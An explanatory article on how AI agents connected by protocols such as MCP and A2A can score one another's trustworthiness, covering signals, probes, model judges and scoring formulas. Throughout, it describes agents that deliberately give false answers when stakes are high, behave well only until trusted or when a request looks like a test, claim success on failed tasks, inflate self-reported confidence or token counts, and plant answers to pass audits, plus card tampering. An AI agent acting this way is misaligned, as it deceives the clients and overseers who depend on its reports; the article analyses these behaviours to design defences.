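# Dynamic trust scores for AI agents that communicate without a central authority

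## Why would agents need to score one another?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose each step of a task. It plans, calls other software, reads the results and continues until the task is finished. Agents now also hand parts of their tasks to other agents, which often belong to different companies. A trust score is a number that one agent keeps to estimate how dependable another agent (its peer) is, and it rises or falls with the peer's conduct. The agent uses the score to decide whether to read the peer's messages, send it work or cut it off.

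### The protocols that connect agents

A language model on its own only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools suggests a list of steps based on guesses about a situation it cannot see, and the user then has to open the calendar and send the email. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to give models access to tools. A protocol is a shared set of rules for exchanging messages, and MCP covers the link from an agent to a tool. The application that runs the model contains an MCP client, which requests a list of available functions from an MCP server. The model can then call those functions, for instance to search a database of flights. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

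Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between agents. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. More than 150 organisations now support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer guide to the version that the project froze in March 2026. Ghumare reduces the protocol to four objects. An Agent Card is a file, usually at a fixed path on the agent's web domain, that gives the agent's name, skills, network addresses and login method. A Task is the unit of work, with an identifier, a state and a history. Messages carry text, files or data between the two sides, and an Artifact is the task's output.

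A software travel agent might need the cheapest fare from Lisbon to Oslo. It reads a peer's card, which lists fare look-ups as a skill, and sends that peer a message. The peer opens a task, moves it from "submitted" to "working" to "completed", and returns an artifact containing a price.

Nearly everything the travel agent learns in this exchange is the peer's own account of itself. Google Cloud's field-by-field reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, calls the card a "self-describing manifest" and defines a skill as something the agent is likely to succeed at, but it lists no field for evidence of past success. A2A also gives skills no fixed meaning. A skill is a name, some tags and a few example requests, which Ghumare compares to product copy, so the client has to use its model or routing table to guess which peer suits a task. The peer also sets the state of the task. "Completed" means only that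 the peer has stopped work and reported success, so a task that returns the wrong fare looks the same as one that returns the right fare.

Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol keeps each agent's inner workings hidden by design. An early version of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* already described the parties as "potentially opaque", and the client still can't see the peer's model, memory, tools or plan, so it has to judge the peer from the outside. This makes commercial sense, because few firms would connect an agent that had to expose its internals to every customer.

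### What disappears without a central party

An agent's opacity would matter less if someone else could look inside it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes closed multi-agent systems, which run under a unified control plane, from open ones, in which agents from many developers work together. A firm that runs a closed system can read the logs on both sides of a hand-over. It can see that the fare agent's database call failed and that the agent made up a price, and it can replace the agent for everyone at once.

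A decentralised system has no central authority. When a travel company's agent requests a price from a fare company's agent, the travel company sees the request and the price returned, and the fare company sees the database call. Neither can order the other to open its logs or dismiss its agent. Ghumare notes that A2A does not supply a standard registry of agents. Clients find peers through a fixed path or through curated catalogues, which each builder has to choose or build. If one client drops a peer, that peer can keep serving other clients, which have no way of knowing it was dropped.

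Language models sometimes hallucinate, or state false things with confidence. In a chat window, a person may catch the error. But Wibowo and Polyzos point out that among connected agents it can lead to a mistaken payment or a corrupted database, and can cascade through a chain of services that trust one another.

### What a valid signature shows

Cryptography solves part of the problem by letting a client detect changes to a signed Agent Card. To sign a card, the server writes it in a canonical form, with fixed field order and spacing, so that the same content always gives the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with a private key. The client fetches the matching public key and checks the signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered a single character.

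Signing an agent's card and checking the signature stops real attacks. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, explains that someone who tampers with a card can send the client's calls to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the agent lacks. Ghumare cites a case that the security firm Palo Alto Networks calls shadowing, where a copy of a trusted card differs from the original only in the address. However, signing and checking are both optional, so a server can sign cards that no client verifies.

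But a careless company can sign its card as validly as a careful one. The signature ties the card to whoever holds the key, but doesn't show whether the fares are right. Ghumare treats verifying the signature as one step and deciding whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key as a separate, later one. The tokens agents use to log in to one another also establish who is calling, but not how good the answer is.

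For a handful of well-known suppliers, a person can make that second decision once and write a list of approved names. Such a list works badly for suppliers nobody has heard of. It also goes out of date, because a supplier can change the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name or key.

### Twelve protocol risks, and one they leave out

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic comparison of the protocols, supports the same conclusion, partly through what it omits. It examines MCP, A2A and two other designs, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats by exchanging protocol documents. ANP gives each agent a decentralised identifier, a name whose ownership the agent can prove without a central registry.

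The team listed twelve protocol-level vulnerabilities, four for each stage of a component's life:

- At creation: weak identity checks, unsigned registration files, names that can collide, and no baseline security policy.
- In operation: no binding between a component and its provider, leaks of context, excessive privileges, and no limits on traffic.
- At update: old credentials that stay valid, roll-backs to vulnerable versions, unverified updates, and drifting dependencies.

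They rated the likelihood and impact of each vulnerability in each protocol from 1 to 3, then multiplied the two ratings. A product of 6 or 9 counts as high risk, and 3 or 4 as medium. No protocol was low risk throughout. In the operation stage, MCP and Agora were high risk and A2A was moderate. ANP did best in the creation stage because it is the only one of the four that guarantees identity cryptographically, but its results in the operation stage were mixed.

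These ratings are expert judgements based on the protocols' specifications. Anbiaee and colleagues say the protocols are too new for incident data, so the ranking shows where a design is vulnerable, not how often those vulnerabilities have been exploited. They also treat A2A's cards as unsigned, but the current version of A2A defines a signature and lets builders decide whether to use it.

The twelve concern whether a component is what it claims to be, whether it holds more power than it should, and whether somebody has altered it. None covers a peer that does poor work, so a builder could fix all twelve and still receive wrong fares from a properly identified peer with minimal privileges. The analysis touches on two problems related to this gap. The first is that A2A does not guarantee semantic validation, which checks a message's content as well as its form. The second is the "rug pull",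 in which a tool or agent behaves well until others depend on it and then turns harmful. A rug pull can pass the initial checks because the agent's identity has not changed, and only a record of its conduct could show the change in behavior.

### Three peers with valid signatures

Suppose the travel agent finds three peers that offer fare look-ups. It has never dealt with any of them, and all three have signed cards that pass the check. The reliable peer is right 98% of the time. The hallucinating peer is right 70% of the time, and its errors are random and unintended. The cheating peer is right 90% of the time and deliberately gives false fares when the stakes are high.

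Suppose the travel agent makes 100 look-ups, 90 for single tickets and ten for large group bookings. A wrong fare costs $10 on a single ticket and $500 on a group booking. These costs are invented. Assume also that the first two peers' errors fall evenly across both kinds of booking.

| Peer | Right | Expected errors in 100 look-ups | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 98% | 2, spread evenly | $118 |
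| Hallucinating | 70% | 30, spread evenly | $1,770 |
| Cheating | 90% | 10, all on group bookings | $5,000 |

The cheating peer is clearly more accurate than the hallucinating peer, but it causes almost three times as much harm. A score that only counts right and wrong answers will therefore rank them in the wrong order, however much data it has.

Small samples also make it hard to tell peers apart. After five look-ups, the hallucinating peer still has about a 17% chance of a perfect record (0.7⁵), and the reliable peer has about a 10% chance of having made a mistake. If the first five requests are all for single tickets, the cheating peer is certain to have a perfect record.

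If the travel agent could easily check every fare itself, it would hardly need its peers. A score makes sense when checking is possible but takes effort, so the agent checks some answers and uses the results to decide how far to believe the rest.

### Trust, reputation and authorisation

Trust here means one party's estimate of how a peer will perform, while reputation is an estimate that rests at least partly on other parties' reports. The travel agent has grounds for trust if it has used the reliable peer forty times and checked the fares. If a hotel-booking agent tells it that the same peer is good, it learns something about the peer's reputation, and the value of that report depends on whether the hotel-booking agent is honest and had any way of knowing.

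Authorisation is permission to do a particular thing, which the owner of a resource grants or refuses. It is separate from trust. A peer may be reliable enough to handle every fare look-up but still have no right to see a traveller's passport number, and an unreliable peer may hold valid credentials. A2A's rules keep permission narrow. When a peer needs a credential or a human approval mid-task, it can put the task in an "authorisation required" state. Ghumare explains that this state authorises nothing by itself, and that the client must not assume a credential from one interruption covers later messages.

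Many scoring systems use a gate, a rule that grants an agent a task, a message channel or a tool only when its score exceeds a threshold. Someone still has to set that threshold by deciding how much loss is acceptable. A score of 0.9 might be high enough for booking single tickets but far too low for group bookings.

### The loop: observe, update, act, share

Systems that score agents differ a good deal in their details, but they run versions of the same loop. In the fare example it goes like this:

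1. Observe. The travel agent records what happened on a look-up: whether an answer came, whether it had the right form, and whether the airline charged that price at booking.
2. Update. It combines the new observation with the old score. Many formulas amount to a weighted share of good outcomes.
3. Act. It sends the next look-up to the peer with the better score, double-checks a doubtful peer, or stops using one.
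4. Share. It may pass its score or its evidence to other agents, directly or through a public record such as ERC-8004, a specification for the Ethereum blockchain. A system that keeps its scores private leaves this step out.

Each action also affects what the agent can observe next. If the travel agent drops the reliable peer after an unlucky early mistake, that peer gets no more look-ups and so has no chance to recover. If the travel agent gives the cheating peer only single tickets, reasonably starting a newcomer on small jobs, the agent collects a long, flawless record with no information about group bookings.

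The observations are mostly rules of thumb, and "execution heuristics" is a convenient name for them, though it is not an established term or the name of a well-known framework. It covers what an agent can observe while a peer works: its error rate, its missed deadlines, whether its output passes a test, and whether it asks for access that the task does not need. It excludes anything fixed before the work began, such as the signature on the card or the list of skills. These are heuristics because each one is only indirect evidence of good work. For example, a fare of $412 when the true price is $389 can arrive on time, in the right format, and pass a plausibility test that would catch a fare of $0.

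## What can one agent observe of another's execution?

Speed and format won't reveal the problem with the $412 fare, so the travel agent needs better signals. It can measure the exchange, run a tool on the output, send the peer test requests, ask another model to judge the reply, or rely on what the peer reports about itself. These signals differ in the resources they require, how easily a peer can fake them, and how much of the peer's inner workings the travel agent has to see.

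### Time, errors and token use

A client can time each reply with its own clock, count the requests that fail and check that a reply has the right fields. This takes almost no computing time. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) puts the time needed to check a reply against a deadline and a budget at 0.45 microseconds, while a model takes half a second or more to write the reply.

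Token use is harder to observe. A token is a fragment of a word, and providers usually charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. Prakash's paper extends the LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP), a research protocol in which agents publish details of their models and can attach conditions to the work they hand over. In one example, a client allows 6,000 tokens for a summary, the peer uses 8,200, and the client's software reports a breach of contract. But if the peer runs on another company's computers, the client has only the peer's own count, and Prakash acknowledges that a peer can misreport it.

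Judging peers by latency and cost can even favour the wrong one. A peer that invents fares will tend to be faster and cheaper than one that looks them up, because it skips the database call.

### Telemetry and cryptographic proofs

*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, October 2026), from the telecoms company Orange, proposes a trust service that scores each agent on measurements that are easy to collect (latency, token use, economic efficiency and telemetry) and on stronger evidence, namely how often the agent's cryptographic proofs pass verification. The score helps decide which tasks an agent may take and whether it keeps its credentials.

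Telemetry is the record that software keeps of its own running. Application-level telemetry covers prompts, messages and tool calls, while system-level telemetry covers processes, file access and network traffic. Budzyn and colleagues warn that an attacker can fully control an agent while its standard health metrics stay normal. A system log might show that the agent read an unexpected file, but without the application log nobody can tell whether a user's request, an attacker's prompt or a hallucination led to it. Budzyn and colleagues point to AgentSight, a tool that works from inside the Linux kernel and links a model's replies to the actions that follow. It has to run on the agent's machine, so a client can't use it on a peer that another firm hosts.

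The proofs are zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that hidden data satisfies a rule without revealing the data. In this design they work as follows:

1. The party that issues a task signs a credential containing a commitment to the task's policy, such as the permitted format of the data.
2. The agent that delegates the task generates a proof that its message satisfies the policy.
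3. The receiving agent checks the proof against the credential.

Checking a proof takes milliseconds, but generating one takes a lot of computation, and Budzyn and colleagues expect that this could add unacceptable delays to agents that are already slow. A peer can't practically forge a proof, but the proof covers only the rule that somebody has turned into equations. A hallucinated or malicious result that fits the policy still produces a valid proof. If the policy requires a positive dollar amount and a travel date, the $412 fare passes, and a peer that hallucinates often could have a perfect verification record.

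The design remains a proposal, and it leaves open how much each indicator should count.

### Was a recorded success earned?

Some tools can check the answer itself. A unit test, for example, runs code on known inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A pass is stronger evidence than a valid format, but someone has to write the test, and the agent may still have done less than a pass suggests.

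Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, measured how often this happens. They audited runs of five agent configurations on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that scripts grade automatically. Their trust layer adds four checks to each recorded score:

- It runs the benchmark's grader again on the saved output.
- It searches the trajectory, the step-by-step record of the run, for the source of each answer value.
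- It compares the agent's claim of success with the new grading.
- It has the agent do the task five times and looks for changes between pass, partial and fail.

A language model helps label some of the evidence by majority vote, but fixed rules decide the verdicts. The benchmark had recorded 84 passes on the 50 tasks that all five configurations repeated, but only 19 (22.6%) cleared every check. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) did.

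A pass that fails this standard can still be correct, because Sediqin and colleagues also reject passes whose grader they couldn't run offline and passes on tasks where the agent's results varied. But leaving out the tasks with no usable grader raises the first figure only to 25.7%.

The repeated runs matter most for a trust score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but passed only 12 of them every time. A client that saw one success on any of those 24 tasks would have a poor basis for expecting the next. Repetition is also expensive, and five runs give only a rough answer. In a second round on 50 of the same 87 tasks, 46% changed band, compared with 25% in the first round.

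A more serious weakness of the search for answer sources is that it rarely catches planted answers written by executed code. When Sediqin and colleagues planted correct answers in runs that their check had cleared, it flagged 36 of 38 runs where the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 where executed code had written it. A fare agent could therefore pass the check just by running a script that prints an invented price.

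### Red Hat's test requests

During ordinary work, a client sees only how a peer handles the requests the client happens to send. The client can also send a probe, a request meant to test the peer. The travel agent, for instance, could test the cheating peer before any money is at stake by asking for a group fare it already has.

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether an agent keeps to the skills it declares. AgentTrust reads the agent's card and generates three kinds of request. For a weather agent, they look like this:

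| Probe | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Current weather in Paris | Look it up and answer |
| Out of scope | Schedule a meeting for tomorrow | Refuse |
| Near miss | Boston's total snowfall last winter | Refuse, because the agent offers only current conditions |

AgentTrust grades the responses with two signals. For the text signal, a language model rates each reply from 0 to 1, using a separate rubric for each kind of probe. For the trace signal, AgentTrust queries MLflow, a logging system, for the tools the agent called. It builds a baseline from the tools the agent uses on in-scope probes, and a model then judges whether each of those tools fits a declared skill.

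AgentTrust starts with the text rating, which the trace can only lower. If the agent calls a declared tool on a request it should refuse, AgentTrust halves the rating for that probe. For example, a reply rated 0.9 would fall to 0.45 if the weather agent had called its weather tool to answer a question about hiking trails. If the agent answers from memory when the baseline shows it normally calls a tool, the rating falls to zero. If the agent calls any undeclared tool, its entire trust score falls to zero.

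The trace shows actions missing from the text. For example, an agent can call a tool it never declared and then politely refuse the request, and the text alone would earn a high rating. An agent can also answer a question about today's weather in Tokyo with general remarks about the climate. Similarly, a fare agent can quote a price without querying a database, which is a common form of hallucination.

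Red Hat reports that violations cluster around near misses, but gives no detection rates. It excludes tool failures from the score because they reflect the reliability of the tool's back end, so a client that needs to measure reliability has to track them separately. The approach is harder to apply to agents with dozens of tools, since a few in-scope probes won't exercise every legitimate tool.

Each probe requires a full request and a judge to read the reply. A peer could also behave well whenever a request looks like a test. AgentTrust derives its probes from a card that the peer's owner wrote, so the owner could predict much of the test. Because AgentTrust tests single exchanges, it would miss a peer that changes its behaviour after several messages.

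### Model judges and confident endings

Red Hat also warns that a judge may share the weaknesses of the agent it grades, and that an adversary could write replies to suit the judge. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that judges make serious errors even when nobody tries to fool them. The study concerns false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task it failed. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database shows none.

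Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 were false successes. Five judge models then read a sample of runs under five prompts. In a further test, the judges also had the full task specification, which the agents never saw.

Judges were measured by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. No set-up scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a transcript contained phrases suggesting completion, judges scored it 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed" on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what had happened. All five judge models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

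Advani trained classifiers, much simpler than the judges, on how often words and pairs of words appeared in the runs. They scored 0.83 on unseen tasks, better than any of the judges, and ran about 3,300 times faster than a judge. Such a classifier needs transcripts with known outcomes from the same kind of work, and a peer that knew which phrases it treated as suspicious could avoid them.

False success also seems to be less common when the other party can check the result. It made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Telecoms is a single domain, and Advani cautions that it can't establish the cause.

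### Does Agoran reward work or prose?

Fixed rules are an alternative to a model judge. Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025), in *Agoran*, built a marketplace where agents negotiate shares of a mobile network for customers such as a video service or a factory. An optimiser proposes three feasible ways to divide the network. Each agent chooses one and writes a rationale, and the marketplace scores both:

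T = 0.15S + 0.85C

T is trust, S is satisfaction and C is coherence. Satisfaction concerns the choice. It gives equal weight to whether the offer is valid, how close it comes to the best available trade-offs, and whether it matches the mediator's recommendation. Coherence concerns the rationale:

C = 0.8F + 0.1L + 0.1E

F is the accuracy of the numbers in the rationale, L is the rationale's logical consistency, and E is its vocabulary and sentence structure. Multiplying the weights shows that accurate numbers make up 68% of the trust score, features of the prose 17%, and the decision 15%. An agent that disagrees with the mediator loses 5% of the maximum score.

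Fluent prose alone adds little to the score, because most of it depends on whether the agent states the right figures, and the agent can get many of those by copying the optimiser's offer correctly. The accuracy rule is also loose. It applies no hallucination penalty to errors of up to 15%, so the $412 fare, which is 6% too high, would still score about 0.94.

The logic score is easier to exploit. It starts at its maximum of 1, loses marks for contradictions and gains marks for words such as "because" and "therefore". Since the score can't exceed 1, these words only help a rationale that has already lost marks. An agent that contradicts itself can use them to regain some of those marks.

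In the trials, a one-billion-parameter Llama model that Chatzistefanidis and colleagues had fine-tuned on sample negotiations scored a perfect 5 for satisfaction but 2.05 for trust, the lowest trust score of the eight models. GPT-4.1 scored 3.88 for satisfaction and had the highest trust score, 4.83. Swapping the two weights in the trust formula would raise the Llama model's trust score to 4.48 and lower GPT-4.1's to 4.05. The swapped weights wouldn't necessarily be better, because the Llama model's perfect satisfaction score may partly reflect a readiness to agree with the mediator. But the ranking depends heavily on the weights, which the researchers leave to the user.

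Ratings by three experts give a partial check on the trust score. The experts also ranked GPT-4.1 highest for the quality of its negotiations. But they rated the fine-tuned small model well above the same model without fine-tuning (3.1 against 1.8 out of 5), whereas the trust score put it slightly below (2.05 against 2.25).

### What unverified confidence did in LDP

The cheapest signal is the peer's own estimate of its work. Prakash (2026), in *LDP*, the paper that introduced the protocol, tested whether this information helps. Three small models gave opinions on each of 15 tasks, and a synthesiser combined them into one answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the result from 1 to 10. The synthesiser worked under three conditions:

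| Information about each opinion | Mean quality | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate confidence and verification status | 7.65 | 1.21 |
| None | 7.85 | 1.84 |
| One model's confidence inflated to 0.99 and falsely marked as verified | 6.85 | 2.66 |

Accurate information made no clear difference, but false information lowered the mean by one point compared with no information. Prakash concludes that unverified confidence does more harm than silence.

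The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Prakash gives no significance test for the drop, which is only about 1.2 standard errors if the two sets of 15 results are treated as independent. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The condition also combined an inflated number with a false mark of verification, so the experiment is closer to a test of forged verification and can't show the effect of an inflated number alone.

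The follow-up paper tested boasting more directly by sending each task to the agent that claimed the highest quality. In a simulation with ten agents, three exaggerated enough to claim the top scores and so received every task. Average quality was 0.55, compared with 0.68 when agents were chosen at random. The set-up made this result almost inevitable, so Prakash varied the number of exaggerators, how much they exaggerated and the total number of agents. Choosing by self-reported quality did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 combinations, mostly those where at least 30% of agents exaggerated by a wide margin.

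A trial with real Claude models had a similar result, but it used only ten tasks. Choosing models based on their claims averaged 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random averaged 9.30. Always choosing the model known to be best also averaged 9.30, so these tasks left little room for good selection to help.

Prakash's remedy is to label each quality claim with its source, which may be the agent itself, the client's software observing past calls, a trusted issuer or an outside benchmark. The label helps only if the client can verify it, and Prakash does not build the system that would issue and sign such claims.

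A trusted server can make it harder for a peer to embellish evidence about itself. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) draws this evidence from skill files, which are text instructions for particular jobs. When a skill file changes, the peer runs a supplied program that turns the old and new versions into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. The peer sends only the difference to the server, which scores how far the change pushes the agent towards seeking sensitive data. The client receives the score but never sees the files.

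The method got the direction of change right for 91.2% of 68 edits. GPT-5.4 got all of them right, but it had to read the files. Leshin and colleagues wrote most of the edits to clearly raise or lower the tendency, so subtler changes may be harder to detect. The scheme could give early warning of a peer that turns harmful after an update, but it assumes the peer cooperates. A dishonest peer can run the program on fake files or leave some out.

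### When only the messages are visible

Red Hat distinguishes white-box evaluation, where the tester can see an agent's tool calls, from black-box evaluation, where the tester sees only the agent's inputs and outputs. An agent can normally do only black-box evaluation of a peer at another company.

| Signal | Available from messages alone? | What a dishonest peer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Latency, errors, format | Yes | Skip the work and reply quickly |
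| Token use | Only as the peer's count | Misreport it |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes, if the peer attaches one | Send a false answer that fits the policy |
| Test of the output | Yes, if the client has a test or a known answer | Prepare for a predictable test |
| Probes | Yes, but only the replies | Behave well when it suspects a test |
| Judgement by a model or classifier | Yes | Choose words that sound right |
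| Tool calls, telemetry, trajectories | No, unless the peer hands them over | Edit or omit records |
| Self-reported confidence | Yes, if the peer states it | Inflate it |

Attention-based signals come from a language model's internal calculations, so they also require access to the model. Of the trust layer's four checks, the client can still repeat a request, and it can rerun the grader if it has one. It can no longer search for the source of each value, which is the most direct way to detect that a fare did not come from a database.

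The most useful evidence left is an outcome that reaches the client from someone other than the peer. If the travel agent books the flight, the airline's charge shows whether the quoted fare was right. This evidence arrives only at booking, and only for quotes the travel agent accepts. A quote that is too low wins the booking and is exposed, but the $412 quote may send the travel agent to another supplier, and then nobody checks it.

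## How do observations become a score that changes over time?

The travel agent gets evidence about a peer one look-up at a time. On Monday a reply comes late, on Tuesday a fare proves correct, and on Friday the airline charges more than the peer quoted. The travel agent needs a rule that turns each observation into a change in the peer's score.

Most published rules use weighted sums, moving averages or counts of good and bad outcomes, and several combine these methods. The same record can produce very different scores because the rules differ in how quickly they discount old evidence and how much more heavily they weight failures than successes.

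### Weighted sums

Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, propose a security architecture that gives each agent the score

T = αB + βR + γH + δC

The four ratings measure different things:

- B is recent behaviour, the average similarity between the agent's last w actions and the actions expected of it.
- R is reputation, based on other agents' assessments.
- H is historical performance.
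- C is compliance with policies and regulations.

The weights α, β, γ and δ add up to 1, and whoever runs the system can adjust them. B is calculated over a sliding window of the agent's last w actions. If w is 20, one completely unexpected action lowers B by at most 0.05, and after 20 more actions it no longer affects B. Somebody has to describe what the agent should have done, which is easier for a fare look-up than for an open-ended research task.

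In a weighted sum, strong ratings can hide a weak one. If all four weights are 0.25, a peer with 0.95 for behaviour, reputation and history but only 0.35 for compliance gets 0.80, the same as a peer with 0.80 for everything. In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) avoid this with a power mean. They raise each rating to a negative power p, take the weighted average, and raise the result to the power 1/p, which pulls the score towards the lowest rating. With p = −6, the value in their simulation, the uneven peer would get 0.44 and the even one would still get 0.80. Their system also shifts weight towards whichever rating accounts for the most recent harm, so somebody has to trace each failure to its cause.

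Jamshidi (2026), in *SGTO-MAS*, a method for choosing which agents should work on a query, uses a weighted sum for penalties:

R = ν₁h + ν₂u + ν₃d + ν₄m

This R is a risk penalty, unrelated to Huang and colleagues' reputation rating. The letters h, u, d and m measure hallucinations, unsafe tool use, data leaks and susceptibility to malicious instructions, and each ν weights one of them by severity. If a leak had a weight of 0.6 and a hallucination 0.2, one leak would add as much to the penalty as three hallucinations. The method subtracts R from S, a compliance score whose components depend on the agent's role, so planners and tool users face different expectations. The difference S − R is the signal that changes the agent's trust score.

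Huang and colleagues also reduce trust as time passes:

T(t + Δt) = T(t) × e^(−λΔt)

Here t is the time of the last score, Δt is the time since then, and λ is the decay rate. The score halves every ln 2/λ units of time. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies a similar formula to skills, the packages of instructions and code that agents install. Its default rate of 0.01 a day halves trust in about 69 days, and an update to the skill triggers a fresh assessment. Decay makes sense for software because unmaintained packages collect unpatched vulnerabilities. But at this rate, a fare peer's score would fall from 0.90 to 0.45 after ten weeks without a request, even though the peer had done nothing wrong.

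### Moving averages

A moving average updates the score with each observation:

new score = decay × old score + weight × latest signal

In SGTO-MAS, the decay is λ (a smoothing coefficient here) and the weight is 1 − λ:

T(t + 1) = λT(t) + (1 − λ)(S(t) − R(t))

T(t) is the agent's trust score in round t. If λ = 0.9 and an agent with a score of 0.80 complies well (S = 0.9) without incurring a penalty, its score rises to 0.81. If it also leaks data and incurs penalties of 1.2, the signal is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 and its score falls to 0.69. Jamshidi then limits the result to between 0 and 1.

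In this example, the latest signal has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one before that 0.081. A larger weight for the latest signal makes the score respond faster. *MiniRep* (2026), a study of how to combine the answers of debating agents, updates one of its historical estimates with a coefficient of 0.15. In a plain moving average with that weight, one failure would lower a perfect score to 0.85, and five in a row would lower it to 0.44. The drop would be the same whether the peer had ten earlier successes or ten thousand.

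Some papers write the same calculation as a sum over the whole history. *A Decentralized Quantum-Resistant Notary Scheme for Blockchain Interoperability* (2026) does so for verifiers, the computers that check claims passing between blockchains:

TS(t) = (1 − α) × Σ α^(t−i) φᵢ

TS(t) is the trust score after t rounds, φᵢ is 1 if the verifier acted honestly in round i and 0 if it acted maliciously, and α is the discount factor. The sum equals a moving average that starts at zero, so newcomers score badly. With α = 0.9, a verifier that acted honestly in all of its first ten rounds would reach only 0.65.

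The notary scheme avoids this by using only the latest result while all the results agree, so a verifier gets the maximum score after its first honest round. When the results disagree, the scheme switches to the sum and computes α from their variance, so that an inconsistent record shifts weight towards recent rounds. The paper defends the high initial trust because known participants add the verifiers to a private network. The travel agent can't assume this about a peer it found through a public catalogue.

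### Counting outcomes with the Beta distribution

A moving average stores one number, which doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2014) points out that one good outcome in two and 100 good outcomes in 200 give the same success rate, although a client should be much more confident about the second. Keeping separate counts of good and bad outcomes preserves the amount of evidence as well as the rate.

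Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, developed the standard way to turn those counts into a score, originally for online marketplaces such as eBay. It works as follows:

1. The peer has some unknown probability p of giving a right answer. Before the first look-up, the client treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
2. The peer then gives a right answers and b wrong ones. The chance of such a record is proportional to p^a × (1 − p)^b.
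3. By Bayes' rule, that curve, scaled so that the area under it is 1, describes what the client should now believe about p. It is a Beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and b + 1.
4. The score is the mean of the distribution:

T = (a + 1)/(a + b + 2)

A peer with no record scores 0.5, and one with seven right answers and one wrong answer scores 8/10, or 0.8. A narrower curve means a firmer score. A peer with one right answer in two and a peer with 100 in 200 both score 0.5, but the standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.035. Wang and colleagues turn the curve into a certainty between 0 and 1, equal to half the area between the curve and the flat line the client started from. A record of one bad outcome gives a certainty of 0.25, and a record of 100 bad outcomes and no good ones gives about 0.95.

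Jøsang and Ismail let a client record a half-satisfactory deal as 0.5 good and 0.5 bad, and let valuable deals add more to the counts than trivial ones. Weighting deals by value lowers the score of the cheating peer, which was right on 90 single tickets and wrong on ten group bookings. With equal weights, it scores 0.89. If each group booking counts 50 times as much as a single ticket, in line with the invented costs of $500 and $10, it scores 0.15. This works only if the client knows the stakes and has checked some group bookings.

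For language-model agents, the observations often come from a model's reading of a conversation. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiations, compares two ways of turning these observations into a new score. In one, the model works out the score itself. In the other, a Beta method, the model only counts events in the public transcript, and ordinary code calculates the score. The Beta method prevents calculation errors, but it doesn't correct events that the model has miscounted.

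### Forgetting and penalties

The plain Beta rule assumes that a peer's success probability never changes, as ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) note. But that probability can change suddenly when a supplier replaces the model behind its agent. After 1,000 right answers, a peer could give 100 wrong answers in a row and still score 0.91.

Jøsang and Ismail's solution was a forgetting factor, which shrinks the old counts each time new feedback arrives. Some designs for language-model agents have adopted it, including *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), where each agent keeps discounted counts about its peers because their behaviour may drift. Nipu and colleagues add a heavier penalty for failures:

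- After a success, a becomes γa + 1 and b becomes γb.
- After a failure, a becomes γa and b becomes γb + ω.
- The score is T = a/(a + b).

Here a and b are the discounted amounts of good and bad evidence. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and nothing fades when γ = 1. Each failure adds ω units of bad evidence, where ω is the penalty, so successes and failures count equally when ω = 1. Nipu and colleagues keep a separate a and b for each of five aspects of trust, such as factual reliability and behaviour.

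The score of a peer with a constant success rate settles around a level that follows from the rule. Let ρ be the probability that the peer succeeds. Each look-up adds ρ to the good count on average and ω(1 − ρ) to the bad count, while forgetting removes a fraction 1 − γ of each. The averages stop changing when the gains equal the losses:

(1 − γ)a* = ρ, so a* = ρ/(1 − γ)

(1 − γ)b* = ω(1 − ρ), so b* = ω(1 − ρ)/(1 − γ)

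The asterisks mark the settled values. Dividing a* by the total cancels 1 − γ:

T* = ρ/(ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

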